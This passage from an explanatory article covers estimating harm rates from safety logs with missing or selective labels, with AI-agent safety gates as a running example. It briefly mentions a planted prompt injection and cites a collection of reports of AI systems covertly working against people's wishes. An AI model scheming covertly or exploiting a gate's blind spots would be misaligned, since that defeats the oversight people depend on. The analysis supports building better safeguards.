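# Learning what is unsafe from logs that rarely contain unsafe behavior

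## What a safety log records and what it leaves out

Robots, self-driving cars and software agents usually operate under precautions and leave a record of what they did. Engineers use these records to learn which actions are dangerous. They may train a classifier to flag risky actions or a new control policy to avoid them, or they may only want to know how often harm occurs. Existing records are useful for this because nobody has to risk further harm to collect them. But a careful system has few accidents, so its record contains few examples of what the engineers want to recognize, and a perfect system's record would contain none. In traffic research, *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls it a paradox that the crashes most worth preventing are seldom observed. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds that rarity causes the most trouble where situations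 can vary in many ways at once, and describes the same problem in medical diagnosis and aerospace.

A *safety log* is a fixed record of situations, the actions taken in them and, for some of those actions, whether harm followed. The symbol x denotes a situation together with an action. Y is 1 if the action is unsafe in that situation and 0 if it is safe. R is 1 if the log contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. Y has a value even when R = 0. If somebody stopped an action, Y represents what would have happened had it gone ahead. The *harm boundary* divides the safe x from the unsafe ones. If the same x only sometimes ends in harm, the boundary lies where Pr(Y = 1 | x) crosses the level of risk that the operator will accept. The *behavior policy* is whatever determined the logged actions, including the system's decision rule, any filters and refusals, and any human who takes over control.

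Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from stored data without trying anything out, tend to assume that the data include unsafe behavior. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for instance, uses data that were collected by an unknown behavior policy and contain both safe and unsafe trajectories. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead work with data that contain no unsafe transitions, or at most 100 in a separate small set. They observe that existing methods then treat every logged state as equally safe.

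### One agent, three logs

Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's computers proposes 1,000,000 actions, such as editing a file, sending an email or deleting a database. A gate, which checks each action before it runs, blocks 100,000 of them. The other 900,000 run, and 450 of those, or one in 2,000, cause harm.

The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a gate of this kind for the company's coding agent, an automated check that lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones while the agent looks for another route. The scale is realistic too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents). About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8 percent looked irreversible. These percentages are rough, because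 an AI model made the classifications and Anthropic could see little of what its customers' systems did afterwards.

The company in the example could keep its record in three ways.

| | Log A: all outcomes | Log B: reported incidents | Log C: safe actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled unsafe | 450 | 90 | 0 |
| Labeled safe | 899,550 | 0 | 899,550 |
| Executed, no label | 0 | 899,910 | 0 |
| Executed, deleted from the log | 0 | 0 | 450 |
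| Blocked, outcome unknown | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Log A holds the outcome of every action that ran. Records this complete are hard to find. In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,118 attempts by trained robot policies at 12 tabletop tasks, each judged by an operator. Of these attempts, 73 percent were failures (botched tasks, not injuries). None of the eight comparable benchmarks they considered had published its attempts as a labeled collection.

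Log B labels only the 90 incidents that somebody reported. The other 899,910 executed actions are unlabeled, including 360 that did harm. Public databases of AI incidents resemble the labeled part of this log. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes entry into such a database as a funnel in which someone must first detect the harm, then recognize it as a failure of an AI system, before further filters apply. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts track who publishes and do not estimate how often incidents happen. *SafeMIL* (2025) gives an example from driving, where a few trajectories are known to be bad (running a red light, driving too close to other cars) and a large unlabeled collection of human driving may contain the same faults.

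In log C, someone has deleted the incidents. Ordinary data cleaning can do this without any intent to hide them. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot learning, most existing datasets are heavily skewed toward successful expert demonstrations, and their makers frequently discard failed and near-failed attempts.

### Why unsafe cases are scarce

Harm may simply be rare. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers. That rate implies about three such crashes in the whole record, which is very little data for fitting a boundary between safe and unsafe driving. The 450 harmful actions among 900,000 are scarce in the same sense.

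Somebody may also step in and prevent the harm. During 2019 the same company's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator behind the wheel. When an operator took over, there was no record of what would have happened otherwise, so Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, simulated it. They ran the driving software forward for a few seconds from the car's position and speed at takeover and, where the simulated paths overlapped, modeled how the other road user would have reacted. Fewer than 0.1 percent of takeovers led to simulated contact. But 29 of the 47 contacts in their data, which also cover 65,000 driverless miles, were simulated. A log of actual contacts would have missed these, including five of the eight severe enough to set off an airbag. Schwall and colleagues treat the simulated outcomes as informative but not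 definitive.

Similarly, in robotics, Xue and colleagues describe data collection in which someone halts a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The log then ends in a state that counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the collision. The 100,000 blocked actions in the running example were also stopped before their outcomes could occur. Because the gate does not block actions at random, the remaining actions are a biased sample of those the agent proposed.

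Some harm also goes unlabeled. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimate that about 60 percent of US crashes that damage only property, and 32 percent of those with injuries, are never reported to police. The unreported crashes tend to be milder. The gap is large enough that Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for injury crashes. Language-model services have no police reports to draw on. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered public reports of AI systems covertly working against people's wishes, says many cases never become public, partly because confidentiality prevents some professional developers from sharing transcripts and less technical users may not recognize the behavior as worth reporting.

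A missing label can also become a wrong one. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated robot episodes that had all been flagged as successes, but 238 of 500 had failed on a transfer task and 159 of 500 on an insertion task. An analyst who treats every unlabeled action in log B as safe makes the same error 360 times.

Whether a longer log helps depends on which of these causes is at work. If harm is merely rare, a log ten times as long will hold about 4,500 incidents instead of 450, and estimates will improve. The longer log will also hold a million blocked actions, but their outcomes will all still be unknown. If harm goes unreported, more data will bring more reports, but the unreported share will stay unknown. An audit of unlabeled actions could estimate that share, but it would have to be large, because only one in every 2,500 of those actions is a hidden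 incident.

### When outcomes are missing

In 1976, Donald Rubin sorted incomplete data into three classes according to what determines whether a value is missing. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate the classes with a school survey of age, gender and obesity in which some pupils do not give their weight. If pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the answers are *missing completely at random* (MCAR). If teenagers of certain ages refuse to answer out of rebelliousness, the gaps depend on age, which the school knows for everyone, and the answers are *missing at random* (MAR). If obese pupils don't answer out of embarrassment, the gaps depend on the missing answer itself, and the data are *missing not at random* (MNAR).

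In a safety log where x is always present and only Y can be missing, the classes become conditions on the chance that the log contains an outcome:

- MCAR: Pr(R = 1 | x, Y) is the same number for every case.
- MAR: Pr(R = 1 | x, Y) = Pr(R = 1 | x), so that the chance may vary with what the log records but not, beyond that, with harm.
- MNAR: the chance differs between safe and unsafe cases even when x is the same.

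A company that checks the outcomes of only a random tenth of its actions has MCAR data. A gate that decides only from features stored in the log produces MAR data. If a supervisor stops an action because of something on the screen that the log does not store, and what the supervisor saw is related to harm, the data are MNAR. Logs B and C are MNAR by construction, because safe actions never receive a label in B and outcomes are missing from C exactly when they are harmful.

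The name "missing at random" misleads many readers, since the gaps can be highly systematic. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that researchers used the term inconsistently, and proposed standard definitions. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, adopt a strict version in which the condition must hold for every pattern of gaps that could arise, not only the one that did. They write R = 1 for an observed value, as above, while Mohan and Pearl write it for a missing one.

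MAR is useful because it lets the recorded cases stand in for the others. It implies that

Pr(Y = 1 | x) = Pr(Y = 1 | x, R = 1),

or in words, that among actions alike in everything the log stores, those with a known outcome are unsafe as often as those without one. Averaging the right-hand side over all proposed actions then gives the overall rate of harm. The step needs some recorded outcomes at every x, a condition that statisticians call *overlap*. A gate that blocks every database deletion can satisfy MAR and still leave the analyst without a single deletion to learn from.

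The data cannot settle whether MAR holds, as *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) notes. Mathur and colleagues use a result that helps explain why. Given overlap and mild technical conditions, exactly one MAR distribution reproduces the observed data, so a MAR explanation always fits. Mohan and Pearl derive tests for some MAR models, but there is nothing for such tests to compare when Y is the only incomplete variable. The case for MAR therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the outcomes went missing. The owner of an automated gate is better placed to know this than most survey researchers, because the gate's inputs are on file. When a human supervisor makes the decisions, the reasons usually go unrecorded. Storing more of what the supervisor saw may turn an MNAR log into a MAR one, although Mathur and colleagues show that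 adding a variable, even one with no missing values, can also make MAR fail where it held before.

A quantity is *identifiable* when the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. In log A, the rate of harm among executed actions is identifiable and is 450 in 900,000, within sampling error. The rate among all proposed actions is not identifiable unless the analyst assumes something about the blocked ones, because log A would look the same whether all of them or none of them would have been harmful. Mohan and Pearl, who use the word "recoverable" instead, stress that no algorithm can produce an estimate of an unrecoverable quantity that is sure to approach the true value as data accumulate. Econometricians use the term *partial identification* for cases where the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range without fixing it.

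### When only one class has labels

*Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* is the task of training a classifier when only members of one class are ever labeled. As Bekker and Davis explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2020), an unlabeled case either belongs to the other class or belongs to the labeled class but was never labeled. In medical records, for example, a diabetes diagnosis shows that a patient has the disease, but the lack of one may only mean that the patient never saw a doctor.

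In log B, the *class prior*, the share of cases that belong to the labeled class, is 450 in 900,000, or 0.05 percent. The *labeling propensity*, the chance that a member of that class is labeled, is 90 in 450, or 20 percent. The analyst sees only the product of these two numbers, 90 in 900,000. Ninety incidents that were all reported would give the same count as 9,000 incidents with one in a hundred reported. PU methods address this with further assumptions, commonly that the propensity is constant or depends only on recorded features. Bekker and Davis point out that even then the data are MNAR in Rubin's scheme, because members of the other class are never labeled.

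Log C also has a single labeled class, but that class is "safe" instead of "unsafe". With only safe examples, the task is one-class classification. Adding an unlabeled batch of new actions makes it PU learning with "safe" as the labeled class. Papers on PU learning call the labeled class "positive" in either case, which can cause mistakes. A classifier that recovers 99 percent of the positives catches nearly all harm if "positive" means unsafe, as in log B. If it means safe, as in log C, the classifier lets nearly all safe actions through, and the 99 percent figure doesn't measure how many unsafe actions it also lets through.

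"Coverage" is just as easy to misunderstand. For data, it means how well a log represents the situations and actions that a new policy or classifier will meet. Li and colleagues use it this way when they object that tests of driving simulators add up kilometers instead of checking coverage of dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility together. In statistics, coverage means how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value. Waymo publishes 95 percent confidence intervals for its crash rates in a comparison limited to surface streets. Those intervals could have exactly 95 percent coverage and still be no guide to crash rates on freeways.

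## How the behavior policy decides which harms get a label

A classifier trained on recorded outcomes learns only about the actions that the behavior policy allowed. Its error depends on how the blocked actions differ from the allowed ones.

For any situation-action pair x, the risk of harm splits into a recorded part and an unrecorded part:

Pr(Y = 1 | x) = Pr(R = 1 | x) × Pr(Y = 1 | x, R = 1) + Pr(R = 0 | x) × Pr(Y = 1 | x, R = 0).

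A log that keeps a row for every proposed action supplies three of the four quantities on the right. The last one, the rate of harm among cases without an outcome, is missing. An analyst who uses the recorded rate Pr(Y = 1 | x, R = 1) as if it were the risk makes an error of

Pr(R = 0 | x) × [Pr(Y = 1 | x, R = 1) − Pr(Y = 1 | x, R = 0)].

The error is zero only if every case at x has a recorded outcome, or if recorded and unrecorded cases at x are harmful equally often (the missing at random, or MAR, condition). If the policy is good at stopping harm, the term in brackets is negative and the risk estimated from the log is too low.

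### A gate that knows more than its log

Suppose an AI agent receives 10,000 requests that look alike in the log. Half come from a dangerous context, such as a session in which an attacker has planted instructions on a web page. The gate can detect the dangerous context, but the log does not record it. The gate blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and none of the others. Dangerous requests that run cause harm 40 percent of the time, and the other requests never cause harm.

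Of the 5,000 dangerous requests, 250 run and 100 of those cause harm. All 5,000 harmless requests also run, so the log contains 100 harms in 5,250 executed requests, or 1.9 percent. Without the gate, all 10,000 requests would run and 2,000 would cause harm, or 20 percent. In the decomposition above, executed requests contribute 0.525 × 1.9 percent, or 1 percentage point of risk, and blocked requests contribute 0.475 × 40 percent, or 19 percentage points.

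Ten million requests of the same kind would give the same 1.9 percent with a narrower confidence interval. Storing the context would help much more, because the analyst could then see that harm followed 100 of the 250 dangerous requests in the log and none of the 5,000 others. Each group makes up half of all requests, so the estimate would be 20 percent. But this works only because the gate missed some dangerous requests. If it had blocked them all, the log would hold 5,000 safe outcomes, and no extra column could show how often dangerous requests lead to harm.

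### Selective labels

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Data are *selectively labeled* when earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. In their main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) write the observed value as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator that is 1 if the outcome was visible and 0 if it was not. If a database keeps only this product, a 0 can mean either that the outcome was safe or that nobody observed it. Liu and colleagues also warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators, such as those applying the EU AI Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy.

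Selective labels are easy to confuse with covariate shift, where the mix of cases differs between the training data and later use but the risk at each x stays the same. Analysts correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to cases the training data underrepresent. If MAR and overlap hold, selective labels are a form of covariate shift and the same correction works. It doesn't help with the 10,000 requests, because they all have the same x and would get the same weight.

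Random label noise makes some recorded outcomes wrong. If safe and unsafe labels flip equally often, and less than half the time, the estimated risks all move toward 50 percent, but riskier kinds of case still rank above safer ones. In the gate's log, every recorded outcome is correct, but the ranking can still change. Suppose a second kind of request causes harm 5 percent of the time and the gate never blocks it. A classifier trained on the log would estimate the risk at 5 percent for the second kind and 1.9 percent for the first, although the first is four times as risky without the gate.

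In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) measured such a reversal in heart medicine. They trained three models on the electrocardiograms of emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive test, to predict which patients would go on to receive a stent or bypass. Among catheterized patients, the models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits in which doctors had ordered neither catheterization nor a stress test, and checked the predictions against major cardiac events in the next 30 days. The AUROCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients whom the models rated as riskier tended to have fewer events.

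The change of outcome may explain some of the fall, because a cardiac event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because models for types of heart attack that tend to be visible on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709 against the same cardiac events, whereas a model for unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.310.

Schubert and colleagues explain the reversal by what doctors know and the ECG lacks. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else looks worrying, such as the symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore goes together with disease that the ECG cannot detect. By Bayes' rule,

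odds of harm among recorded cases = true odds × Pr(R = 1 | x, Y = 1) / Pr(R = 1 | x, Y = 0).

In the simulation with fully targeted testing, the corresponding ratio for undetectable disease is about 6 at the most normal-looking ECG and 1 at the most abnormal. A model trained on tested patients learns the inflated risk at the normal end. Weighting the simulated patients by the ECG alone left the reversal in place. Weighting by the true chance of being tested removed it, but that chance depends on the doctors' extra information, which a real log in the same situation does not contain. A safety gate usually lowers the odds of harm instead. In the example, 5 percent of the harmful requests and 64 percent of the harmless ones run, which shrinks the odds of harm among the requests that run by a factor of about 13.

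### How outcomes go missing

Some outcomes are missing because the system never tries the action. These outcomes are missing at random (MAR), but there is no overlap, as with a gate that blocks every database deletion. Estimating them requires either an occasional trial of the action or an assumption that justifies extrapolating from similar actions. If the system sometimes tries the action but avoids it when something outside the log suggests danger, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

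In the hidden-context example, the labels for blocked actions are missing not at random (MNAR), and saving the gate's inputs would make them missing at random (MAR). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, draws on experience with a microlending company's data to describe what analysts can and cannot test with records of past decisions. If a new lending rule is stricter than the old one, the applicants it would newly refuse received loans under the old rule, so the company knows whether they repaid. If the new rule is more lenient, the company has no repayment history for the applicants it would newly accept. Similarly, an analyst could use a gate's log to work out how many of the 100 harms a stricter gate would have prevented, but not how many new ones a looser gate would allow.

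Episodes that a supervisor stops before any harm occurs are usually MNAR, because the supervisor reacts to warning signs that the log doesn't record. An automatic brake that fires at a recorded distance from an obstacle would produce MAR data, but without overlap, since no episode continues past that distance. Doctors who forecast neurological recovery have a similar problem, because treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates models with standard measures where the outcome is certain, and elsewhere uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. Like Waymo's simulations of what would have happened without a takeover, these guesses can't be confirmed from the original record.

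If people report incidents only when the harm is severe, whether a harmful action gets a label also depends on the severity of the harm, and the data are MNAR, like those in log B. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives the example of patients whose decision to see a doctor depends on their finances and the severity of their symptoms. If the recorded features fully account for severity, the labeling propensity depends on x alone and some PU methods apply, although the data remain MNAR. Recording every outcome, mild or severe, would solve the problem. Without that, if people report every severe harm, the analyst can still estimate the risk of severe harm, because the log is complete for it, but not the risk of mild harm.

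Filtering before storage makes the data MNAR when the filter depends on the outcome, as in log C. Deleting an incident also removes x, so the analyst may not even know that records are missing. If the log kept the situation and action from each deleted record, the analyst could see which outcomes were missing. If the analyst also knew that the filter removed all harmful actions and nothing else, they could recover every missing label by marking those actions as unsafe, although the data would still be MNAR. A filter that depends only on x, such as one that drops every session from the company's test accounts, leaves the data MAR and makes estimates unreliable only for the kinds of session it drops.

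### Bail hearings and child-abuse calls

Courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how earlier bail decisions censor these outcomes for anyone a judge detained. New Hampshire can refuse bail outright to people arrested for murder, so there may be no record of comparable defendants who went free.

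De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the cases experts find easiest may never receive a label, because all the experts make the same decision. Overlap then fails even if the analyst has all the information the experts had. The usual correction weights each labeled case by one over its chance of being labeled, but there are no labeled cases of this kind to weight.

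A test of the idea used 83,311 referrals to the child-abuse hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014, taking only the first referral for each child. Call workers decide which calls merit an investigation, and only investigated calls have a known outcome, defined as whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days. One model predicted the workers' decisions, and another, trained on the investigated calls, predicted removal. When the first model predicted with high confidence that workers would dismiss a call, the second also predicted a fairly low risk of removal. There were few such calls, and adding them to the training data as safe cases made no difference to overall performance.

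The researchers then altered the data by setting both the decision and the outcome to "no" for every call with a predicted chance of investigation of 90 percent or less. In the altered data, workers dismissed many calls and were always right to do so. The removal model now did badly on the dismissed calls, and tests on labeled calls alone did not reveal this. Agreement among experts can therefore hide a large blind spot, but in the county's real data the blind spot looks small. That judgment rests on comparing two models' predictions, since nobody knows what happened to the children in the dismissed calls.

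Randomization can recover some of the information missing from selective labels. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's advice. If a court assigns the advice at random, the two groups of defendants contain, on average, the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges release fewer of these people in one group, they must be detaining correspondingly more of them. The court can therefore estimate the difference between the two policies' errors, but not either policy's total error. A company that assigns two gates at random could compare them this way. For an algorithm that has never made live decisions, the data give only a range for this difference.

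### Treating agreement as a label

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the experts' own decisions as labels in cases where outcomes are rarely observed. A model first learns to predict those decisions from x. Where it predicts less than a 5 percent chance that an expert would let the outcome be observed, the analyst uses the expert's decision as the label. All other labels come from recorded outcomes.

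De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, developed this into a method called *label amalgamation*. When a single expert judges each case, one expert may handle every case of some kind, and that person's habits can look like a consensus. The method therefore estimates how the predicted decision would change if each expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and discards cases where one or a few experts drive the prediction. They prove that amalgamation brings the labels closer to the truth on average if, where experts agree, their decisions are right more often than the labels they replace.

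Whether the experts meet that condition is the central dispute. Data on their decisions cannot resolve it, as De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge, because experts who share a false belief are just as consistent as experts who share a true one. The researchers simulated both cases, using the vital signs of real emergency patients and 20 invented triage experts. The recorded outcome was hospitalization, but some patients needed priority care without being admitted later. When the experts were reliable about those patients, amalgamation raised AUROC from 0.796 to about 0.86. When every expert turned away every woman, it lowered AUROC from 0.795 to 0.602. With a weaker bias, where experts turned away 80 percent of the women who needed priority care, AUROC was still 0.807, because decisions that vary this much seldom reach the 95 percent threshold for agreement.

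The researchers suggest looking for warning signs by comparing how often the model selects each group before and after amalgamation, which requires no true labels. The gap in selection rates between men and women shifted by 0.59 in the simulation where the method failed and by 0.10 to 0.21 in the other biased simulations. A large shift may also be a legitimate correction, so someone who knows the field still has to interpret it.

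In a study of 46,544 Allegheny referrals, a model trained only on removals gave little priority to calls where investigators later confirmed the allegation or offered the family help. Amalgamation found more of these calls without losing precision on removals. This is good evidence that the workers' agreement to investigate was informative. The evidence is weaker for safety logs, where we also need to know whether agreement *not* to proceed was correct, because the study's predictions could be checked only on investigated calls.

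Amalgamation has two further difficulties with an automated gate. In the hidden-context example, the gate blocks 47.5 percent of requests that look alike, far below 95 percent, so amalgamation would not apply to them and the estimate would stay at 1.9 percent. The method addresses missing overlap but not hidden information. A single software gate also applies its rule consistently, even where the rule is wrong, so using its verdicts as labels would teach the new classifier the old rule, including its mistakes.

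### Retraining a safeguard on its own log

Companies often update a safeguard with data it helped produce. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, propose this loop as a general design for AI systems. A predictor that uses little compute scores each possible interaction, a system that uses more compute carries out those that score above a threshold, and the outcomes update the predictor. They present the loop as a way to save computation and caution that it does not replace exploration where the predictor is uncertain. In a safety gate, the same loop can erase the evidence that justified the gate. The table shows the example with the gate blocking different shares of dangerous requests.

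| Dangerous requests blocked | Requests executed | Harms recorded | Recorded rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 50% | 7,500 | 1,000 | 13.3% |
| 95% | 5,250 | 100 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 5,050 | 20 | 0.4% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

The risk without a gate is 20 percent in every row. Suppose the company replaces the 95 percent gate with a classifier trained on its log. The classifier uses only logged features and blocks any kind of request with an estimated rate of harm above 5 percent. It estimates 1.9 percent for these requests, so the next 10,000 all run, and the number of harms rises from 100 to 2,000. A classifier trained on that second log estimates 20 percent and blocks them all, so the third log contains no outcomes for such requests. If the company trains only on its latest log, whether the next classifier blocks them will depend on how it extrapolates from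 other kinds of request.

Keeping the old logs would help, because the first two together contain 2,100 harms in 15,250 executed requests, or 13.8 percent, which is still above the limit. But that figure mixes outcomes from two policies, understates the true risk, and will go out of date if the requests change.

The loop can also preserve unnecessary caution. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example. In it, 90 percent of the population has the feature x = −1, 10 percent has x = 1, and everyone has the favorable outcome, which in lending means repaying. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and accepts people for whom θx is at least zero. Any positive θ accepts only the 10 percent. Since they all repay, retraining on their records pushes θ up to B. With everyone's outcomes, the best value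 would be 0, so the retrained model is as far from the right answer as the allowed range permits. The population never changes in this example, so the whole error comes from the missing labels. The proposed remedy is to train on actual outcomes for accepted cases and on worst-case outcomes, within assumed limits, for rejected ones. In the paper's lending experiments, this came close to the results of training with every label.

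When a gate wrongly allows an action, the log may record a harm that counts against the mistake at the next retraining, but when it wrongly blocks one, the log contains no evidence of the mistake. A small random audit of blocked requests would supply evidence of which blocks were right and which were wrong. In the example, the company could run 100 of the 4,750 blocked requests, with their original context, in an isolated copy of its systems. If the copy behaved like the real systems, about 40 of the 100 would do harm. With a margin of ten percentage points either way for chance, that rate would put the overall risk between about 15 and 25 percent, which is enough to reject the log's figure of 1.9 percent.

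## What can be concluded when missing labels depend on harm

To estimate how much harm all proposed actions would cause, an analyst has to account for the blocked ones. This is easiest when the data are missing at random (MAR) and there is overlap, so that every kind of action has some chance of running. Let π(x) = Pr(R = 1 | x) be the chance that the log contains the outcome of an action of kind x. Under these two conditions,

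Pr(Y = 1) = E[R × Y / π(x)],

where E is the average over all proposals. The analyst adds up 1/π(x) over the recorded harms and divides by the number of proposals. Take the 10,000 look-alike requests from the previous section, and suppose the log does store their context. Dangerous requests run with probability 0.05, so each of the 100 recorded harms counts as 20. The total is 2,000 harms, or 20 percent, which is the true rate.

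Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and Liu and colleagues use it to get exact answers from selectively labeled data. It can also forecast the results of an untried policy. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) multiply each weight by the new policy's chance of taking the action. If a new gate would let half of the dangerous requests through, each recorded harm counts as 0.5/0.05 = 10 harms, and the forecast is 1,000 harms.

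The weights make the estimate unstable when π(x) is small. At π(x) = 0.001, a single harm counts as 1,000, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the log happens to contain none, one or two. If a gate always blocks some kind of action, π(x) = 0 and the weight 1/π(x) is undefined. MAR and overlap can both hold only if the gate's decisions are partly random, for instance because it lets through a random few of the actions it would otherwise block.

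### The range without assumptions

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers MAR rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments, and recommends starting with no assumption at all about why data are missing. The overall rate of harm, like the risk at each x, is the sum of a recorded part and an unrecorded part. In log A, the recorded part is 450 harms in 1,000,000 proposals, or 0.045 percent. The unrecorded part is the share of blocked actions, 10 percent, multiplied by the rate of harm among them, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

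0.045% ≤ Pr(Y = 1) ≤ 10.045%.

Economists call these limits *Manski bounds* or worst-case bounds. They are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the log. The range is 10 percentage points wide, which is the share of actions that the gate blocked. A longer log would not narrow the range, because it would contain proportionally more blocked actions.

Sampling error is separate from the uncertainty caused by missing labels, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) emphasizes. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) accounts for both. It uses Manski bounds to study other ways of matching reviewers with papers, then moves each end of the range outward to allow for chance. In log A, this would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the 10 that come from missing labels. Log B has a much wider range, from 0.009 to 100 percent,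 because it has 90 confirmed harms and no confirmed safe actions.

An old objection is that such ranges are too wide to be useful. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a worst-case treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, and Cochran later played it down for this reason. Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data establish, and that any narrower range depends on assumptions. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a tradeoff he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

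The range of possible risk can be narrow for some kinds of action even when the overall range is wide. Suppose the company accepts a risk of up to 5 percent. If the gate blocks only 1 percent of file edits, and recorded harms amount to 0.1 percent of all proposed edits, the risk of an edit lies between 0.1 and 1.1 percent, so edits are on the safe side of the harm boundary. For the look-alike requests without a stored context, the range is 1 to 48.5 percent, so they could be on either side. An analyst can sort every kind of action this way into safe, unsafe or undecided. It is also sometimes possible to compare decision rules without the missing labels. Liu and colleagues show that when the data are enough to prove an existing rule inefficient, they can construct another that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing labels turn out to be.

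### Assuming that blocked actions are riskier

A natural assumption is that blocked actions would have caused harm at least as often as executed ones. In log A, 0.05 percent of executed actions caused harm, so at least 50 of the 100,000 blocked actions would have done so too. This raises the lower limit on the harm rate across all actions from 0.045 to 0.05 percent, which is the estimate obtained by ignoring the gate's selection. The upper limit stays at 10.045 percent, so the assumption does not give someone deciding whether to loosen the gate the tighter upper limit they need.

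This assumption can also be false. A gate that reacts to alarming words may stop mostly harmless actions. In the heart study described earlier, doctors tested the patients who worried them, so the patients with no recorded outcome were probably the safer ones. A gate that is right on average may still be wrong for some kinds of action, which matters if the analyst applies the assumption separately at each x.

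### Assuming that risk changes smoothly

Where the gate blocks every action of some kind, an analyst can only extrapolate from similar actions that ran. Khan and colleagues do this without trusting a fitted model beyond its data. They assume that the risk p(x) cannot change faster than some rate L, so that for any two kinds of action

|p(x₁) − p(x₂)| ≤ L × d(x₁, x₂),

where d measures how different they are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Suppose the gate blocks every command that deletes more than 100 files, and commands that delete about 100 files cause harm 2 percent of the time. If the risk changes by at most one percentage point per 100 files, a command that deletes 300 files has a risk between 0 and 4 percent. For one that deletes 1,000 files, the range is 0 to 11 percent.

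Each executed action gives an upper and a lower bound on the risk of a given blocked action, and the analyst keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound. Khan and colleagues prove that blocked actions never tighten the bounds on one another, which makes the calculation simple. They use inverse-probability weighting where there is overlap and add these bounds for the rest. In two tests on partly simulated data, the resulting ranges contained the true value and were narrower than ranges computed without the smoothness assumption.

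The answer depends on the choice of L and of the distance measure. If risk among executed actions changes faster than L allows, L is too small. But executed actions can't show that L is large enough for the actions the gate blocks. Safety gates are a hard case because designers tend to put a threshold where they expect the risk to jump. Distance is also difficult to define for an AI agent's actions, since changing one character in a command can make it delete a whole disk instead of a temporary folder. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values of L to see how the conclusion changes. Their method deals only with missing overlap. If the gate acts on information outside the log, the risk estimates for executed actions are already wrong before the method extrapolates from them.

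### Limiting the effect of hidden information

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, address hidden information directly. They limit how much the risk of unrecorded cases can differ from that of recorded cases with the same x. In one version, the analyst assumes that blocked actions are at most Γ times as dangerous as executed ones. Setting Γ to 1, with blocked actions also no safer than executed ones, gives MAR, and a large enough Γ gives back the Manski bounds. Applied to log A as a whole, the assumption gives these upper limits:

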